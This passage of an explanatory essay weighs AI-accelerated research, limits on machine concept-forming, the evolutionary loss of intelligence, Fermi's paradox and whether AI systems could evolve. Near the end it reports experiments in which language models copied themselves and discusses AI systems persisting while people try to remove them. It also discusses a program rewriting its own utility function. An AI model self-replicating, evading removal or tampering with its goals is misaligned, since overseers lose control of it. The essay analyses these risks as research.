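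They then estimate where AI research stood, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. With computing power fixed, a model gains one point on the index when its algorithms become roughly 15 per cent more efficient. Efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so effort has had to grow as fast as efficiency to sustain that rate of progress. AI could therefore sustain progress on its own only if each extra point made research at least 15 per cent more productive.

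Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still doubtful whether AI benefited engineers. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff believed, the gain was about 9 per cent per point. At 15 per cent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was getting stronger but was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They call the calculation rough, and several inputs are guesses, including how much of the companies' research spending goes on AI labour.

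METR published newer evidence on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week study of Anthropic with access to confidential research and unreleased models. Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had probably been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was uncertain. If that share is right, the pace would have risen only about 1.2-fold without AI's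 help.

This is the best evidence so far that the loop Good described exists, but it does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' definition requires progress to accelerate while staff and computing power stay the same, but both have been growing quickly at the AI companies. People also remained in charge, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without them.

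The same study shows how much personal productivity and overall progress can differ. In informal polls, staff said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a figure METR considered unreliable. Suppose it were accurate for half of the work, and the other half, such as waiting for experiments, went no faster. The work overall would then go about 1.85 times as fast, which is close to what METR measured. The match may be a coincidence, partly because the polls describe the latest model and the measured rate covers a year. METR found no convincing evidence that major bottlenecks would slow progress over the following year, but steps that AI doesn't speed up could already be limiting the acceleration.

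Twelvefold productivity would also change the earlier calculation. It comes to 17 per cent per point if spread over 16 points, which is above the threshold, but 13 per cent if spread over 20, which is below it. The newest models are probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even with this optimistic figure, the answer is unclear.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a real acceleration could stop. Suppose a model's training cost has two equal parts, and AI is good at reducing only one. As that part shrinks towards nothing, the total falls quickly at first but never by more than half. They call this a growth spurt. A similar limit could arise if better algorithms help only on larger computers, as some evidence suggests they have so far. Software progress would then stall until larger computers were available. Both cases would set a ceiling for a given stock of machines,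 which people could raise by building more machines or by finding a way to reduce the other part of the cost.

### Ideas that nobody has had yet

Machines might be limited in what they can understand, however fast they become. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner that language models can recombine the concepts in human writing but cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw experience. They call this the abstraction barrier.

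They illustrate it with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but where the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. That test may be too demanding, because no person before Newton could have passed it either, and physicists needed more than two centuries of experiments and new mathematics to get there. A fairer test would be whether many copies of the model, given laboratories and a few centuries' worth of thinking time, would invent calculus. Nobody can run that test properly, because far too little writing survives from before Newton.

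The computer scientist Neil Lawrence gives a reason machines might be worse than people at forming concepts. People take in and pass on information so slowly that they have to compress the world into a few powerful ideas. A machine that can absorb whole libraries has less need to do this. Current models use human abstractions well, but they learned them from people, who had to compress what they knew.

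The mathematical results of 2026 are only partial evidence against the barrier. A machine can prove an old conjecture with existing concepts, so a new proof does not show that it can invent a concept as useful as the group or the derivative. The evidence would be much stronger if mathematicians began to adopt machines' definitions because they made other problems easier. In the natural sciences, a new concept would also have to pass experimental tests.

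If the barrier is real, machines could still far exceed people in speed, memory and numbers, and so solve problems at a much higher level. But their range would be no wider than ours, and unlike Deutsch's universal explainers, they would depend on people for the ideas they worked with.

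## Whether intelligence would last in a post-human future

The ancestors of whales evolved legs and later lost them, and a species could gain and lose intelligence in the same way. So even if minds can become more intelligent than people, they might not stay that way.

### How a trait disappears

The Mexican tetra, a small river fish, has good eyes, but its populations that live in dark caves are blind. Their embryos begin to form eyes, which then degenerate. Eyes use energy even where there is nothing to see. In 2015 Damian Moran and his colleagues estimated that vision takes about 15 per cent of the resting energy of a young one-gram fish. Where food is scarce, a fish that saves this energy is more likely to survive. Some of the genetic changes that shrink the eyes also seem to give the fish more taste buds, so blindness may partly be a by-product of selection for a better sense of taste.

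A mutation that removes an organ that lowers fitness can spread quickly. If the mutation raises fitness by 1 per cent, it takes about 920 generations to go from 0.01 per cent of a population to half.

A useless trait can also decay when it doesn't reduce survival or reproduction, because selection no longer removes mutations that damage it. In the example where thinking depends on a thousand genes, selection kept the average person at about two harmful versions. Without selection, mutation would add an average of 0.02 harmful versions per generation, so after 5,000 generations, or 125,000 years, the average person would carry about 100.

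One human relative, *Homo floresiensis*, may have evolved a smaller brain. Some researchers think it descended from *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about twice as large, while others think its ancestors had always had small brains. Even if its brain did shrink, its sophisticated tools suggest that it kept much of its ancestors' intelligence.

### The permanence argument

Karl Schroeder's science fiction novel *Permanence* (2002) applies this reasoning to whole civilisations. It offers an answer to Fermi's paradox, the question of why we see no sign of other civilisations, which the physicist Enrico Fermi asked around 1950. *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov, 2005) cites an estimate that Earth-like planets in our galaxy are on average 6.4 billion years old, nearly two billion years older than Earth. A civilisation might need only about ten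 million years to cross the galaxy, so older ones have had plenty of time to reach us.

Schroeder's explanation runs roughly as follows:

1. Selection maintains intelligence only while it helps its bearers to reproduce.
2. Intelligence helps mainly with problems that a species has not met before.
3. A technological species removes such problems from its surroundings, and with them the advantage of being intelligent.
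4. Technology also depends on a stable society, and over millions of years every society breaks down.
5. Descendants that can live without tools then replace those that cannot.

One of his characters compares people with crocodiles. People could use machines to move into a swamp or drain it, but a crocodile only has to swim and eat. After a war or a religious uprising stops the pumps, the crocodiles will return. Ćirković's essay, also titled *Permanence*, quotes the novel's account of a civilisation that knew its predecessors had declined in this way and tried to avoid the same fate. Its descendants on every world still evolved into animals with no tools or culture.

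Easy conditions can lead to the loss of abilities. In 1967 Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the genetic material of a virus into a test tube with everything needed to copy it, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh tube. Shorter strands took less time to copy, so they came to outnumber the longer ones. After 74 transfers the strands had lost 83 per cent of their length, including the parts that the virus had needed to infect bacteria.

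However, technology doesn't make life easy in the same way. Heating and farming help people survive a winter, but they don't help them outwit each other. As long as cleverness helps people compete for partners or wealth, and this affects how many children they have, selection for it can continue even if everyone lives in complete comfort. Miles relies on a similar premise when he argues that culture ended selection for intelligence.

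Schroeder's character also claims that whatever a species masters becomes instinct, as throwing has, and that physics could too. This confuses habit with inheritance. An experienced driver hardly thinks about changing gear, but the driver's children still have to learn. An inherited skill at physics would have to evolve, and selection could hardly produce one if technology kept changing. Simpler abilities might evolve, though. The palaeontologist David Raup suggested in 1987 that animals on other planets could evolve radio communication, and some fish on Earth already signal to one another with electric fields.

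### Safeguards and ruins

Ćirković and colleagues raise several objections, none of which they consider decisive. One is that an intelligent species could foresee its decline and build layers of safeguards, each a backup for the others. Suppose there are ten, each with a one in ten chance of failing in any century, and engineers repair every failure before the next century. If the failures are independent, all ten will fail together about once in a trillion years. But if a single disaster could destroy them all, and had a one in 100,000 chance of happening in any century, the average wait would fall to ten million years. The objection therefore depends on whether a civilisation could keep its safeguards independent, perhaps by spreading them over many planets. A slow loss of intelligence would be especially dangerous because it would affect everyone who maintained the safeguards.

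They also argue that the permanence argument assumes a limit to what there is to know, whereas mathematics is inexhaustible. Ćirković describes a related proposal by the astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov, in which intelligence ends once it has explained everything. The objection works against Lipunov, but Schroeder needs only a limit to the knowledge that helps a species reproduce, since mathematicians could still die out if mathematics stopped being useful, even with endless theorems left to prove.

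The objection about ruins is much stronger. Ćirković and colleagues point out that archaeologists exist because cultures leave objects that outlast them. Even in Schroeder's story, a civilisation can last for millions of years before it declines. That would be enough time to build a Dyson shell, a set of structures around a star that collect most of its light. The shell would give off heat that astronomers could detect, and it might survive long after its builders. Searches of nearby stars have not found one.

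Their calculation of timescales is less convincing. They assume a slow decline would help explain the silence, but a civilisation that declined slowly would remain visible for longer. Schroeder's explanation works only if civilisations decline quickly or leave very little behind.

### The Intelligence Principle

The historian of science Steven Dick took nearly the opposite view in 2003. Under his "Intelligence Principle", quoted in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, preserving and improving knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution. He added that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He concluded that if civilisations are common, most of the intelligence in the universe may now belong to machines.

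Dick's principle is an assumption about how cultures behave, and they could behave differently. Bans on embryo editing, for example, already close off one possible route to higher intelligence. A weaker version of the principle is easier to defend. Among many cultures, some will probably choose to raise their intelligence, and if this makes them more powerful, they may spread at the expense of the rest. But this version relies on competition, so it holds only while extra intelligence brings an advantage.

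The two views differ most about very old civilisations:

| | Permanence argument | Intelligence Principle |
|---|---|---|
| What they have become | Animals without technology | Machines far more intelligent than people |
| What we might find | Ruins, with toolless descendants living nearby | Signs of enormous amounts of computation |
| What would count against it | A working civilisation hundreds of millions of years old | Many civilisations that could have raised their intelligence and let it decline |

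We have found none of these things, but this is only weak evidence about which view is right. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no other civilisation ever arose close enough for us to notice. Suppose also that, if some did arise, the chance of silence is 80 per cent under Schroeder's permanence argument and 10 per cent under Dick's principle. The overall chance of silence is then 90 per cent on Schroeder's view and 55 per cent on Dick's, so silence favours Schroeder's view by a factor of only 1.6. If the chance that no civilisation arose nearby is 99 per cent, the factor falls to about 1.007.

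The silence could also have other explanations. Civilisations may destroy themselves, or gamma-ray bursts, which are huge explosions in space, may have wiped out complex life across much of the galaxy until recently. Machines might be in places where few people have looked. *Galactic Gradients* proposes that they would move towards the cold outer parts of the galaxy. Because Landauer's limit falls with temperature, a computer that can shed its heat at 30 kelvins instead of 300 could in principle use a tenth as much energy.

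The details of Schroeder's mechanism matter less if minds stop evolving by natural selection. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a later review, objects that he wrongly assumes evolution will always work as it has so far. If engineers copy and repair machine minds, mutation need not erode a useless ability, and an ability that uses a lot of energy can survive just because its owners value it. But machine minds could still compete with one another.

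### Efficient minds that nobody would want to be

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom argued that such competition could preserve intelligence while eliminating much of what makes it worth having. He described two ways this might happen, both among software minds that can copy themselves.

Post-human minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, because a mind that planned or calculated for itself would fall behind one that used the best available module for each task. Eventually there might be only modules exchanging information, with no unified mind and possibly no conscious experience, even if the economy kept producing new technology.

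Minds might also lose play, art, humour and friendship. Bostrom suggested that people enjoy many of these things partly because they once advertised their ancestors' health and ability. If minds could let others inspect their abilities directly, they would no longer need such displays. Minds that only worked would then have more resources to copy themselves.

A small difference in growth would be enough. Suppose two groups start at the same size. The first grows by 10 per cent a year, while the second spends a tenth of its surplus on things it enjoys and grows by 9 per cent. After 500 years, the group that only works will be about 96 times as large. The second group could limit its pleasures to keep up, but then it would lose the enjoyment it was trying to protect.

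Bostrom's proposed remedy is a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a machine. It could change which minds do best by taxing, subsidising or banning some ways of life. In the example, a tax of a tenth of the faster group's surplus would reduce its growth to 9 per cent and stop the change. The singleton would have to act before minds that opposed the policy became too powerful.

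This would work only if the singleton valued the right things. If it made a terrible mistake, the mistake might be permanent, and people would have no other state to escape to. Bostrom's scenarios are also uncertain, because conscious experience may be inseparable from the flexible thinking that competition rewards, and minds that play may make more discoveries than minds that only work. If so, competition would preserve at least some of what we value without intervention.

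### A mind that can rewrite its goals

Bostrom feared what selection would do to machine minds, while Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that without selection they would stop doing anything.

His example is a program that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three grid. A utility function, a rule that scores each outcome, gives the program 100 points for putting the tiles in order and subtracts one for each move. From the example's starting position, the program can finish in two moves and score 98. If it could also change the utility function, it could give itself an infinite score for any arrangement of the tiles. No solution to the puzzle could beat that, so the program would make the change and leave the tiles alone.

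Menezes thinks that every sufficiently intelligent designed machine would reach this point, because a far more intelligent machine could open any lock people build. Minds that evolve would avoid it, since those that stopped trying to persist would disappear. He adds that a better lock could make a machine more dangerous by giving it more time to start an evolutionary process before it found a way to change its goals.

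The standard reply is that an agent judges a change of goals by the goals it has now. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that most agents would therefore have reason to keep their goals, because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. In the puzzle, changing the utility function scores −1 by the original rule, because it takes a step and leaves the tiles out of order, while solving the puzzle scores 98. Menezes gets his result by using the new rule to judge the decision to adopt it. Similarly, a parent could refuse a pill that would make them perfectly happy and indifferent to their children, even though they would be glad afterwards to have taken it.

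Menezes may still be right about some machines. A designer who wants a program to solve puzzles could accidentally build one whose goal is a high number in a certain part of its memory. That program might well change the number directly. But it would have a reason to protect the memory and its power supply, so it would not necessarily become inert.

A machine that did become inert would probably not last long either. Its owners would replace it with one that worked and make more copies of the replacement, so in practice few machines would be completely free of selection.

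### Whether AI systems could evolve

Natural selection does not require DNA. It can act on AI systems if four conditions hold:

- Copying: existing systems give rise to new ones, either by themselves or with people's help.
- Variation: the systems differ from one another.
- Inheritance: new systems resemble the ones they came from more than they resemble the rest.
- Selection: the inherited differences affect how many copies a system leaves.

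Inheritance has to be accurate enough to preserve an advantage. If a useful trait lets one type of system make three copies in the time its rivals make two, more than two-thirds of those copies must keep the trait for it to last. If only half kept it, the system would produce one and a half copies with the trait for every two that a rival made, and the trait would disappear. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so they easily meet this condition. Variation therefore has to come from sources other than copying errors, such as further training, changes to a system's instructions, or what it stores in memory.

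People already create these conditions when they copy AI models, modify them and keep the most useful versions. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, credit Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry with distinguishing such "breeder" settings, where people control reproduction, from open "ecosystems", where they do not. Dogs evolved largely under breeders and mostly suit their owners, while rats evolved in cities without people controlling their breeding, which favored traits that helped them spread.

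People disagree about how close AI is to being an ecosystem. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and his colleagues at Fudan University reported that they had given two language models suitable tools and told them to copy themselves. One succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. This shows that AI systems can meet the first condition in a helpful environment. To evolve on their own, they would also have to keep finding computers to run on while people tried to remove them, and pass on differences that helped them do so.

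In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) report that Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how near it is. They answer that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable precautions. This is a reasonable argument for inexpensive measures, such as monitoring whether systems copy themselves, but it doesn't show that the danger is close. Rana and Singh want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when a system has become able to evolve, which would help make the dispute testable.

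Evolution would not necessarily make AI systems more intelligent. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray started a computer simulation called Tierra with a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, sometimes with errors. Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They could not reproduce alone, but they spread by using their neighbours' copying instructions. Several small AI models can run on the expensive hardware that one large model needs. If AI systems could spread by simple tricks, selection might favour smaller and less intelligent ones, much as it favours fish without eyes in caves. If they had to outwit people or one another, selection could favour greater intelligence.

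### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

AI could also enter evolution as part of a larger unit that includes people. Biologists call the formation of such a unit a major transition in individuality. Mills and colleagues quote a definition in which things that could replicate independently before the transition can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, are an example. They descend from a bacterium that an ancient microbe took in, and they can no longer live on their own.

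In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI might undergo a similar transition. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, they think the outcome depends on how societies govern the use of AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) writes that for the transition to happen, pairs of humans and AI systems would have to vary, produce new pairs, and pass on their differences, so that some kinds of pair left more descendants than others.

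Today's language models do not meet these conditions. Companies retrain and update them, and Rainey describes them as lasting without reproducing. They may change which people have more children, but earlier tools such as ploughs did too. He suggests that selection could act on human-AI pairs if AI systems formed evolving populations of their own and became dependent on people, or if parents passed their systems on to their children. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that the second route requires only copying the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's.

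Parents could easily copy their AI systems for their children, but selection would also require the resemblance to last. Most people use models from a few companies, so families' systems differ little, and a child would soon replace an inherited system with a newer one. If only 5 per cent of a difference between parents' systems reached their children, and people who became parents were on average half a standard deviation above the rest in some useful feature of their systems, selection would raise that feature by 0.025 standard deviations per generation (0.05 × 0.5). Companies would probably replace their models dozens of times in the 25 years of a generation.

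Businesses may be a more likely starting point, because they could reproduce much faster than families. They already vary and compete, but Rainey points out that they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new place and recruit people there to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the types of firm that produced the most successful copies. Each new firm would have different human members and would inherit most of its traits through the AI.

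A unit of this kind need not be a single mind. A lichen, for instance, is a close partnership between a fungus and algae, but nobody thinks it has a mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, separately asks what further organisation would turn a human–AI partnership into a cognitive individual.

Rainey warns that building the AI might not give people control of the new human–AI unit. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes, and the cell's nucleus now controls much of what it does. If AI systems did most of the unit's reasoning, selection might no longer favour people who reasoned well. Human intelligence could then decline while the intelligence of the whole unit increased.
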